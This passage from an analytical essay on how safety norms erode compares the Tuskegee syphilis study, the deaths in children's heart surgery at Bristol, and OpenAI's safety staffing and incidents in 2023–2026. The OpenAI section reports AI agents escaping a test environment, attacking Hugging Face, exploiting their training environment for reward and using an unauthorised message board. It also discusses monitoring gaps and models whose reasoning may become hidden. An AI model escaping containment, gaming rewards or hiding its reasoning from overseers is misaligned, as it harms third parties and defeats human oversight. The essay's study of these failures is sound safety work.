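Congress held hearings, and the government later paid a $10 million settlement, according to UC Law SF, Buxtun's law school. The National Research Act, which President Nixon signed in July 1974, set up a national commission to identify ethical principles for research and recommend rules. It also required institutions to have a review board if they applied for Public Health Service funding for research on people. The commission was temporary and advisory, much less than the panel had asked for.

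Hundreds of institutions already had review committees, so the 1974 Act mainly gave those committees legal force. Press coverage had brought the Tuskegee syphilis study to the attention of people who had never accepted its premises. The doctors who reviewed it in the 1960s assumed that the men would not have received treatment anyway and were now past helping. Minutes of a 1965 meeting at the CDC read, "Racial issue was mentioned briefly. Will not affect the study." The 1969 committee included no lawyer and, judging by the attendance list, none of the men or their representatives. Five of the nine members of the 1972 panel were black, and several were not doctors. The panel's members disagreed about how harshly to judge the study, but none defended it.

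### Had the norm ever covered these men?

The Tuskegee study is a poor example of norm erosion. The doctors deceived the men from the first months, so there was no earlier period of better treatment. The harm grew after 1953 because a better drug existed, but the doctors' idea of what they owed the men stayed much the same.

The clearest evidence comes from Joseph Earle Moore, one of the country's leading syphilis specialists, who supported treatment for patients in general but did not apply that standard to the men in the Tuskegee study. Doctors in Norway had once left nearly two thousand patients untreated because they thought the available drugs were useless. Moore called this "a never-to-be-repeated human experiment", and his 1933 textbook argued strongly for treating latent syphilis. Yet he advised the Tuskegee researchers and told Clark that their study would be of "immense value",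 because syphilis in black patients was "almost a different disease".

The ethical principles that these doctors broke, including consent, were not yet a safety norm, because colleagues didn't enforce them. The principles themselves were not new. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had condemned harmful experiments on people in 1865, and in 1935 the Supreme Court of Michigan said that experiments required the patient's knowledge and consent. Rothman (1991), in *Strangers at the Bedside*, rejects the excuse that research ethics was too new for anyone to have known better. Yet the profession published the Tuskegee researchers' work for decades. Doctors did enforce the expectation that nobody should embarrass the profession in public. Officials reprimanded Buxtun, and colleagues attacked Beecher for talking to the press.

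In the 1975 article *Unethical in Medical Ethics*, Ingelfinger objected to judging earlier experiments, including Tuskegee, by later standards. The objection has some force for 1932, when the study began, and the official panel acknowledged that it had the advantage of hindsight. The objection has very little force for 1969, when the committee agreed that nobody would repeat such a study and then let it continue. Its members knew that the standard had risen but did not apply it to the men already enrolled.

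The answer is less clear for hospital patients in general. Consent had never given them much protection, but they could expect a doctor to act for their benefit. Beecher wrote that researchers had increasingly used patients as experimental subjects since the Second World War, and some doctors kept their patients' trust while pursuing a different goal. That may have been erosion, but it is hard to establish because nobody measured how earlier researchers behaved, and Katz, Brown and colleagues thought that similar ethical problems had existed since research on people began.

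Ivy's testimony shows how easily people can invent a better past. Written standards became stricter between 1947 and the time Beecher wrote, and many patients had never had the protection that Ivy described. Anyone who believed him would wrongly conclude that American researchers routinely obtained consent in 1947 and later abandoned the practice. The men in Macon County had no earlier safeguard for reformers to restore, unlike the German patients whom the 1931 guidelines had protected on paper, so reformers had to extend the norm to them for the first time. Comparing Moore's textbook with his letter to Clark would have revealed the problem at the start, but looking for a decline over the forty years would have missed it.

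## Children's heart surgery at Bristol, 1984 to 1995

Surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, a hospital in the west of England, worked long hours to save the children they operated on, unlike the doctors who ran the Tuskegee study, who never intended to cure the men in it. The surgeons also kept count of the deaths. In five of the seven years from 1988 to 1994, babies under one who had open-heart surgery there died at roughly double the rate elsewhere in England. An anaesthetist began raising concerns inside the hospital soon after he arrived in 1988, but the surgeons went on operating until 1995. The fullest account is the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Learning from Bristol* (2001), which a panel led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy wrote after taking evidence from 577 witnesses, 238 of them parents.

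### A unit that nobody outside was checking

During open-heart surgery, a machine does the work of the heart and lungs while the surgeon repairs the heart. Two open-heart operations caused particular concern at Bristol. The arterial switch is for babies whose two main arteries are attached to the wrong sides of the heart, so that blood returns to the body without picking up oxygen. The surgeon cuts both arteries, swaps them and reattaches the tiny vessels that supply the heart muscle. The other operation repairs an atrio-ventricular septal defect (AVSD), a hole in the centre of the heart that usually comes with a malformed valve.

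In 1984, the Department of Health made Bristol one of the centres it funded directly for heart surgery on babies. Norman Halliday, the official who ran the scheme, told the inquiry that Bristol "did not actually shine as a star", but that the region needed a centre and the unit might improve as it grew. Its two surgeons, James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana, also operated on adults. The heart specialists who diagnosed the children worked at a separate hospital, several hundred yards away up a steep hill, and could seldom help in the operating theatre or in intensive care. After surgery, the children shared an intensive care unit with adults.

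Nobody had set a standard for how many deaths were too many. Hospital doctors chose which parts of their own work to audit. A professional society collected death rates from heart units and sent back national averages, but its secretary, Julien Dussek, said he rarely checked the forms except to see that people had filled in the columns correctly. He once asked a unit to confirm a very low death rate, but he never queried a high one.

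The system relied on self-regulation, but nobody was assigned to carry it out. According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *BRI Inquiry Final Report Summary* (2001), the group that advised on funding thought the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring the quality of care, while the college thought the funding group or the hospital was doing it.

### Stephen Bolsin and his figures

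The first warning came from Wales, which had no children's heart unit and sent patients to Bristol. In October 1986, a Cardiff professor, Andrew Henderson, wrote that people regarded Bristol's surgery as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". Halliday heard about this from the chief medical officer for Wales but did not pursue it, partly because Henderson had supplied no evidence and partly because Cardiff wanted its own heart centre. In 1992, a colleague passed him Bristol's death rates. He did not act on those either, and told the inquiry he lacked the "machinery" to analyse them.

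Stephen Bolsin joined the hospital as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. He noticed that operations took longer than similar ones he had watched at a London hospital, and that children spent longer on the heart-lung machine. A year later, he told the professor of anaesthesia, Cedric Prys-Roberts, about this, and Prys-Roberts advised him to keep a record.

In August 1990, Bolsin wrote to John Roylance, soon to be the hospital trust's chief executive, that mortality among babies was "one of the highest in the country". The letter was mostly about the hospital's application for self-governing status, and Roylance said he read it that way. The inquiry doubted that the message was clear enough. Bolsin said that Wisheart then rebuked him at a meeting for taking the matter to outsiders. Wisheart denied that the meeting had happened, though another anaesthetist remembered Wisheart being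 annoyed about the letter.

Bolsin and a colleague, Andrew Black, began tabulating results for 233 children in July 1992. They misclassified four deaths, but the inquiry judged the data broadly accurate. Over the next two years, Bolsin took his concerns to surgeons, managers and the Department of Health. He didn't show his figures to Wisheart or Dhasmana because he feared losing access to the records. The inquiry accepted that Wisheart was hard to approach, but regretted that Bolsin never tried Dhasmana, who readily admitted his shortcomings. Bolsin was also inconsistent in raising his concerns, telling a department official in February 1994 that there seemed little benefit in her investigating further for the moment.

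The official procedure for complaints about a doctor, known as "Three Wise Men", would probably have been no better. It was mainly for doctors with problems such as ill health, and Wisheart at one time held two of the three posts from which the hospital chose the wise men. He was also the trust's medical director, and Roylance relied on him for advice about the unit.

Colleagues told Bolsin to verify his figures and share them with the surgeons. The advice was reasonable, and nobody told him he was wrong to collect the figures, but it left one anaesthetist with the burden of proof while the surgeons could go on operating without proving anything. The inquiry described Roylance's choice in similar terms. He could insist that someone prove Wisheart wrong before he would act, or he could look into the matter himself, which the inquiry thought he should have done.

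Several people who outranked Bolsin also failed to get an answer:

- In July 1992, Terence English, who had just stepped down as president of the Royal College of Surgeons, looked again at a table of death rates and saw that Bristol's were the worst. He mentioned reservations to Halliday, who thought he meant the low number of operations. The rest of the funding group never heard why he was worried.
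- In December 1993, two professors of surgery, Gianni Angelini and John Farndon, went to see Wisheart with data. A colleague recalled Angelini saying that Wisheart had spoken to them "like a couple of schoolboys". Wisheart remembered discussing only the appointment of a new surgeon.
- In April 1994, the head of anaesthesia, Chris Monk, arranged a private dinner so that Wisheart, Bolsin and Angelini could talk openly. When he asked about concerns, neither critic replied, and the conversation turned to football. Three days later, Wisheart told the trust's board that the unit was getting excellent results with children.
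- That July, Bolsin handed an envelope of data to Peter Doyle, a doctor at the Department of Health, in a taxi. Doyle filed it without reading it, although he did write to Angelini to ask for reassurance.

Monk also tried to get Roylance to read a letter from the anaesthetists about deaths after the switch operation. By Monk's account, Roylance said this was a clinical matter for doctors to resolve. Roylance said he had no memory of it. Two theatre nurses, Kay Armstrong and Mona Herborn, went further than any of the doctors and stopped assisting at switch operations. Armstrong said she could no longer bring herself "to go and scrub for those cases". The nurses felt they had no other way to make their objection known, and the operations continued without them.

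### Joshua Loveday

By the end of 1994, the trust had appointed a specialist children's heart surgeon, Ashwinikumar Pawade, who would start in May 1995. Its new chairman had asked Roylance for an outside review. Dhasmana had given up the switch operation on newborns but still performed it on older children. He planned to operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday on 12 January 1995.

Angelini urged Wisheart to stop Joshua's operation. The evening before it, nine doctors met to decide whether to go ahead, and agreed to consider only clinical factors. One heart specialist said the case was urgent, and Dhasmana's results with older children were within the range the doctors considered acceptable. Everyone agreed there was no clinical reason to cancel, though Bolsin objected on other grounds. Wisheart knew that Roylance was considering an independent review but didn't tell the meeting. He later explained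 that he had wanted to spare Dhasmana more pressure. The inquiry had little doubt that the doctors would have made other arrangements if they had known. Nobody told Joshua's parents about the meeting, and he died after the operation.

As in the Thiokol teleconference, the participants in the meeting had narrowed the question before they answered it. They asked whether the child was fit for surgery, which made it hard to ask whether this team should be operating. Doyle then told Roylance that further heart surgery on babies would be "extremely inadvisable". Roylance asked Wisheart to organise the review, and in February two outside specialists visited Bristol. The hospital accepted their report, sent urgent complex cases elsewhere and waited for Pawade. Death rates fell sharply after he arrived.

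### Misconduct and the club

In June 1998, the General Medical Council, which registers British doctors, found Wisheart, Dhasmana and Roylance guilty of serious professional misconduct. It struck Wisheart and Roylance off the register and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. Roylance no longer treated the children, so his case raised the question of whether a doctor who becomes a manager keeps a doctor's duties to patients. The Privy Council upheld the ruling against him on appeal. The inquiry disagreed with the ruling on this point and criticised him only as a manager.

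Kennedy's panel blamed the hospital's organisation more than individuals. It said that the staff were dedicated and that its report was "not an account of bad people". The panel described a "club culture" in which a few people held too much power and colleagues were either insiders or outsiders. Senior managers stayed out of anything they defined as clinical, which left Wisheart to vouch for his own unit. Younger consultants thought that speaking out was unsafe.

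The Bristol inquiry's statisticians estimated that between 30 and 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at Bristol from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical English unit. Dyer (2001), in *Bristol inquiry condemns hospital's “club culture”*, reported that these children would probably have survived elsewhere, but the inquiry cautioned that "excess deaths" is a statistical term that doesn't refer to any particular child. Dyer (1999), in *Quality of surgery was not the only problem at Bristol*, reported an earlier estimate of at least 34 excess deaths from 1988 to 1995, the most of any of the 12 centres compared.

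The panel also had specialists review the notes of 80 children, in a sample weighted towards the youngest and those who had died. They concluded that about 30% of the children had received less than adequate care, and that in 9% of cases this might have affected the outcome. Most of the problems were delays before surgery and poor coordination in intensive care, rather than mistakes by one person. Wisheart and Dhasmana had similar death rates for similar operations, so removing one surgeon would probably not have solved the problem.

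### Difficult cases, a learning curve and small numbers

The surgeons had three innocent explanations for their results, and other doctors of the time would have found all of them plausible.

Wisheart said, and still maintained years later, that Bristol treated unusually sick children. The unit did seem more willing than others to operate on children with Down's syndrome, which gave his claim some indirect support. But the inquiry's statisticians found that the mix of cases could not explain the difference in results. Bristol's results were still worse when they left out the two riskiest operations, the switch on newborns and the AVSD repair. A quarter of the excess deaths were of children operated on just before their first birthday, which suggested that the hospital had made some of them wait too long.

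Dhasmana spoke of a learning curve, in which results with a new operation start badly and improve with practice. This was a common view, and one expert told the inquiry that in the late 1980s every unit would probably have persevered. In some ways Dhasmana acted responsibly. After five newborns died following switch operations, he stopped in September 1992, went to Birmingham to watch a more successful surgeon, and gave the operation up in 1993 when he still couldn't match him. But Bristol's death rates for babies didn't show the expected improvement between 1988 and 1994, while rates across the country fell substantially.

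Bristol is an awkward case of norm erosion because the inquiry saw a failure to progress, not necessarily a decline. Other hospitals had raised their standard while Bristol's stayed where it was. A colleague comparing the unit only with its own past would have noticed little wrong. Turner's idea of an incubation period fits Bristol better, since warnings accumulated for years and people kept finding reasons to discount them.

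The best of the three defences was that the numbers were too small to draw conclusions from. The table shows Bristol's death rates for open-heart surgery on babies under one and the national figures the inquiry compared them with.

| Bristol figures for | Bristol | United Kingdom (years covered) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1987 | 27% | 22% (1984–1987) |
| 1988 | 37.9% | 22% (1984–1987) |
| 1989/90 annual report | 37.5% | 18.8% (1988) |
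| 1990 | 12.8% | 15.8% (1990) |
| 1991 | 30% | 15.8% (1990) |

Suppose a unit operates on 40 babies a year and each has a 20% chance of dying. It would average eight deaths a year, but by luck alone it would have twelve or more, a death rate of at least 30%, in about one year out of eleven. If it had 36 deaths in three years, the death rate would still be 30%, but the chance of a result that bad by luck would be below 1%. Bad luck was therefore a sound defence of a single year's results, and even sounder for a single type of operation, but it was much weaker for several years combined.

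The Bristol doctors added their results together, and by 1989 the totals were consistently poor. The statisticians told the inquiry that a standard test on three years of results at a time would have shown a significant difference from the national rate. But national figures arrived about 18 months late, so the doctors could not have seen this difference until 1990, just as their own results for that year were looking much better. They reasonably took some comfort from the improvement. The inquiry thought that by 1992, after the 1991 figures, the doctors had enough evidence to know there were questions to answer.

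The data also had flaws. Units probably underreported deaths to the national register, which would have made Bristol look worse by comparison. But the doctors needed only a reasonable suspicion to pause and investigate, and they had that well before anyone could have proved that the unit was unsafe.

### A running score for deaths

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every few months as data accumulate will eventually produce a false alarm about a good unit. A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score and setting the alarm limit high enough to allow for repeated testing. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied one to Bristol's data in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*.

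The test compares two hypotheses. On the first, a child with expected risk *p* really does have that chance of dying. On the second, the odds of death are *R* times higher, which makes the chance *Rp*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*). After each operation, the test asks how much more likely the outcome was on the second hypothesis than on the first. For a death, this ratio is *R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*), and for a survival it is 1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*). Taking natural logarithms lets the ratios be added up, so each operation contributes

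*y* · log *R* − log(1 − *p* + *Rp*),

where *y* is 1 if the child dies and 0 if the child survives. Deaths push the total up and survivals pull it down. Here are six invented operations with *R* set at 2, to look for a doubling of the odds.

| Operation | Expected risk | Outcome | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Survived | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 20% | Died | +0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 50% | Died | +0.29 | 0.70 |
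| 4 | 5% | Died | +0.64 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 20% | Survived | −0.18 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 10% | Died | +0.60 | 1.76 |

The death in the third operation adds less than half as much as the one in the fourth, because the third child was much sicker before surgery. The test therefore accounts for a surgeon's objection that he takes the hardest cases, provided that the expected risks are right. If those risks are too low, a good surgeon's results will look poor.

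The limit depends on the error rates the hospital will tolerate in the test. If it accepts about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real doubling, the limit is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A total below −2.94 would count as evidence against a doubling. So the total hasn't reached the limit yet, even though four children have died when about one death was expected. Three more deaths in a row at 20% risk would take it to 3.30, above the limit.

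Bristol's 1989/90 annual report gave death rates for babies of 37.5% at Bristol and 18.8% nationally. At those rates, the total would rise by an average of about 0.09 per operation and reach the limit after roughly 35 operations. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that, with reasonable limits, the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 national register was published. Even allowing 18 months for those figures to arrive, this would have been about a year and a half before Joshua Loveday's operation.

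An alarm doesn't say what is wrong. Someone would still have had to find out whether the cause was surgery, delay, intensive care or bad data, and Bristol already had people asking. But it might have removed the need for an anaesthetist to accuse a senior surgeon, since everyone would have agreed on the limit before knowing whose results would cross it. (Researchers could in principle use the same arithmetic on AI incidents.)

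### After Bristol

The surgeons' society began collecting individual surgeons' results in April 1997, before the inquiry reported, and its president would ask any surgeon whose results fell outside set limits to explain them. The government made hospital trusts legally responsible for the quality of care and set up a national inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement. After the inquiry, it also promised to publish individual surgeons' death rates. In response, Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2003), in *Surgeon specific mortality in adult cardiac surgery*, compared crude death rates with rates adjusted for patients' risk. Crude rates could penalise surgeons who accept the sickest patients.

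Kennedy's panel made almost 200 recommendations, including regular checks that doctors remain competent and a duty to tell patients when something has gone wrong. Both took more than a decade to become requirements. The checks started in 2012, and the duty of candour took effect for NHS trusts in 2014. In 1998 Parliament had passed a law to protect whistleblowers, but the inquiry concluded that it would not have covered Bolsin if he had gone public.

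Later inquiries found much of the same pattern elsewhere in the NHS. Robert Francis's 2013 report on Mid Staffordshire hospital described a board that concentrated on finances and targets and did not listen enough to patients or staff. In 2015, Bill Kirkup reported that better care would probably have saved 11 babies and one mother at a maternity unit in Morecambe Bay, where staff had closed ranks against criticism. In 2022, he found that 45 of the 65 baby deaths he examined in East Kent might have been avoided, and he called for better ways to distinguish real signals from random variation in hospitals' results. In June 2025, the health secretary ordered a national investigation into maternity care.

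Perrow objected that investigators study only the systems that failed, and his objection applies to these inquiries too. But the inquiries show that collecting more data after Bristol did not guarantee that anyone with authority would act on it.

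## Safety staff and warning signs at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set up several teams to study the dangers of its own AI models, whereas at Bristol nobody had the job of checking whether too many babies were dying. By the end of August 2026, OpenAI had closed two of those teams and reportedly dissolved a third. That July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) left the environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, and another member of its safety staff resigned and publicly criticised its culture. Critics see a decline in these events. OpenAI denies it, and has since paused training and held back a new model.

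### The teams that closed

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the work 20% of its computing power over four years, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report that draws on CNBC's reporting. AI researchers and product developers both need computing power, so the promise committed OpenAI to giving up some that it wanted for other purposes.

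Transformer, in *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who left OpenAI in the first months of 2024. The company reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). He said he had given up equity to be free to criticise the company. In May, Sutskever and Leike announced their departures within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI then closed the team, which had lasted ten months, saying that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts".

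Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest of these criticisms to check, because OpenAI presumably knows who used its machines. But OpenAI's promise of computing power ran for four years, so it could have fallen short in the first year and made up for it later without breaking the promise. OpenAI closed the team before anyone could tell whether it would keep it.

The preparedness team, which tested models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, changed leaders several times. In July 2024, OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Madry, to research on reasoning and said he would still work on safety. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later took charge of recruiting, and in December 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, a small group that explained the company's purpose to staff and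 the public, and described the change as a routine reorganisation. It reportedly dissolved the preparedness team that August.

OpenAI's explanation for closing the Superalignment team has some merit, since a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may hear about a problem sooner than one in a separate department. But a separate team has a leader who can object on its behalf and a budget that outsiders can ask about. After OpenAI spread the work across the company, it became much harder to tell whether the company was doing more safety work or less.

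### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July and promised a review under its Safety and Security Committee. It published the results on 26 August. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release, so a safety check just before release would have come too late.

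People at OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models under test reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June failed to stop the evaluation.

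Months before the attack, two employees had also emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them in late September, in an article that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

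The emails are good evidence of production pressure, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from the employees, whom the newspaper didn't name. Their warning was about monitoring in general and may not have covered the tests that led to the attack. Executives at a large company probably receive many warnings, most of which come to nothing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster".

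The team that saw the models on the internet in May could have pressed for a halt, and whoever received the June alert could have stopped the evaluation. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman wasn't closely involved. Some staff reportedly knew that the agents were using an unauthorised message board, but apparently didn't tell Stuckey or the other executives responsible for responding. If so, this resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

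In August, OpenAI accepted that earlier signals could have prevented the breach, and found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. It also concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) as of security. This is more serious than admitting to a missed alert, because better security can contain a badly trained model but won't remove the behaviour.

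According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in late October that it had replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The result is encouraging, but a replay tests a monitor on an attack that its designers already know about. The rate of false alarms also matters. If the monitor wrongly flagged one test run in a hundred and the company did 10,000 runs a week, staff would have to look into about a hundred false alarms a week, and a real alert could easily end up like the one in June.

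### Three dismissals and a resignation

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, were mainly concerned that people might lose the ability to read AI models' reasoning. Many current models write out their intermediate steps before answering, which lets researchers look for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's staff used these written steps to investigate the July attack. Over the summer, researchers at AI companies discussed new designs in which models would write down fewer steps. Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning.

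The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the article confused, but the company began looking for the source of a leak. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

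OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They say they received no written explanation of what information they had mishandled. The table gives the reasons they say they heard. METR, which Korbak mentions, is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It had investigated the attack with Redwood.

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's answer |
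|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's secrets, and had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year before, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

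OpenAI rejects this version. In a statement printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), it said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company says they broke the rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the messaging app they used, Signal, wasn't approved, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI won't say what else they did, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

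OpenAI had tolerated blunt criticism from these people before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a public post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. While working at OpenAI, Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. So OpenAI probably didn't fire them for criticism alone. But this doesn't rule out their other claim, that OpenAI punished them for working closely with outsiders, since the reasons Korbak and Balesni recall concern such work.

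Both sides could be partly right. A company may have a reasonable rule about approved channels and still enforce it more strictly against staff it finds inconvenient. The Journal reports that investigators also called in other employees, but OpenAI hasn't said whether any of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes a more innocent explanation from Balesni himself, who said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

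The case resembles Aschenbrenner's in 2024. OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and he claims he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. Two such disputes look worse than one, but any company with valuable secrets will sometimes investigate leaks, and safety researchers have more reason than most colleagues to talk to outsiders.

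Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have changed how the remaining staff behave. Korbak said that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Such fear can silence people whether or not their employer would punish them, and it did silence some of the American physicians surveyed in 2009. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that it would probably have said so in any case, so the rules it writes will be better evidence than the statement.

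David Robinson resigned later in October. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear, whereas advanced AI needs precautions like those used in nuclear power and aviation. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and failing to take enough care. OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary.

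Robinson's testimony is valuable because he knew what had gone into those reports. But he was mostly criticising OpenAI's approach of learning from its releases, which it had relied on for years. If that approach stayed the same while the models became more dangerous, Robinson may be right about the danger even if OpenAI's standards did not fall.

### Pauses and outside investigators

OpenAI can support its reply by pointing to work it has stopped. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. In late September it paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests reportedly didn't reliably stay within its limits. Rivals keep training and selling models during such a pause, so it is better evidence of a working safety norm than any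 statement about culture. Someone at OpenAI was able to stop work that the company wanted to do, which the engineers at Thiokol couldn't do.

On the other hand, OpenAI made these decisions after the attack had become public. State attorneys general, including Iowa's, had demanded answers in August, and lawmakers were also asking questions. Outside pressure may therefore explain some of the caution. When the two employees wrote their emails, nobody outside knew of a problem, and OpenAI put its schedule first. Its response to the next private warning would be better evidence of its norms than its response to a public attack, but outsiders are unlikely to hear about a private warning that it handles well.

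OpenAI also gave outside investigators at METR and Redwood internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and their published report revealed how large it had been. Staff disagreed about how much access to give. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. In the end, METR carried out a limited inquiry.

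From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each of the two groups also tested OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company. They found several weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive material. OpenAI probably wanted to do more than look safe, since it let outsiders search for weaknesses from inside the company, but it kept control over how much of what they found became public.

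In November, OpenAI admitted four groups for longer projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months and may explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz understood Altman's September promise to mean access like an employee's, and says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of it. He notes that the groups can't use the company's internal chat system, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them will check whether it follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also called it a retreat. Still, OpenAI gave outsiders more access than it had before July, which is evidence against a simple decline.

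### Ordinary failures in a fast-growing company

Another, less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI grew faster than its security. Joshua Saxe, a former leader of AI security work at Meta who is now chief technology officer of a security firm, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had "scaled at a blistering pace over four years". Independent researchers had found bugs that let them read employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations. These bugs were unrelated to how OpenAI tested its models, so they suggest general carelessness rather than a particular loss of concern about AI risk. Security advisers in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise point to gaps in monitoring and governance.

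OpenAI's competitors Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped testing environments and attacked other systems, which makes it harder to blame one company's culture. Kokotajlo, a prominent critic of OpenAI, called it "in some sense" an OpenAI-specific problem, but added that the others were not much better. The Times counted a dozen or so incidents at OpenAI, the most known for any company, while California's attorney general puts the number at 80 or more. But OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' past activity, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents, so we can't use these totals to judge which companies are more careful.

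Fast growth doesn't explain everything. Saxe also said that OpenAI had focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its infrastructure, which is itself a form of production pressure. Fast growth also doesn't explain the executives' reply to the two employees, who had pointed out the gap in monitoring and asked for it to be closed.

OpenAI's conduct before July looks like a dangerous failure to keep up, but not necessarily like norm erosion. Nobody has shown that it once monitored its tests more strictly and then relaxed. Its models became more capable, and monitoring that may have been adequate for earlier ones no longer was. Turner's incubation period describes this better than norm erosion does, as it did at Bristol. The best candidate for an actual fall in standards is OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team, which it publicly promised a share of its computing power and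 then closed within a year. But OpenAI may have spent as much on safety research elsewhere in the company, and only its own records would show whether it did.

### What departures and company reports can establish

A resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to leave. It is stronger evidence when leaving costs a lot, as it did for Kokotajlo. But a list of resignations can't show that people are leaving unusually fast. If a company has 100 safety staff and 15% of them leave in a normal year, it will lose 15 people a year even when nothing is wrong, and an article about any eight of them could still look worrying.

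Transformer came closer to a proper measurement by starting from a fixed list. Ten people had contributed to a Superalignment announcement in December 2023, not counting those in administration or communications, and three of them were still at OpenAI five months later. That is a high rate of departure for any team. But the journalist chose the list after the team's leaders had resigned, and it covers one team at its worst moment, so the rate can't be applied to the whole company.

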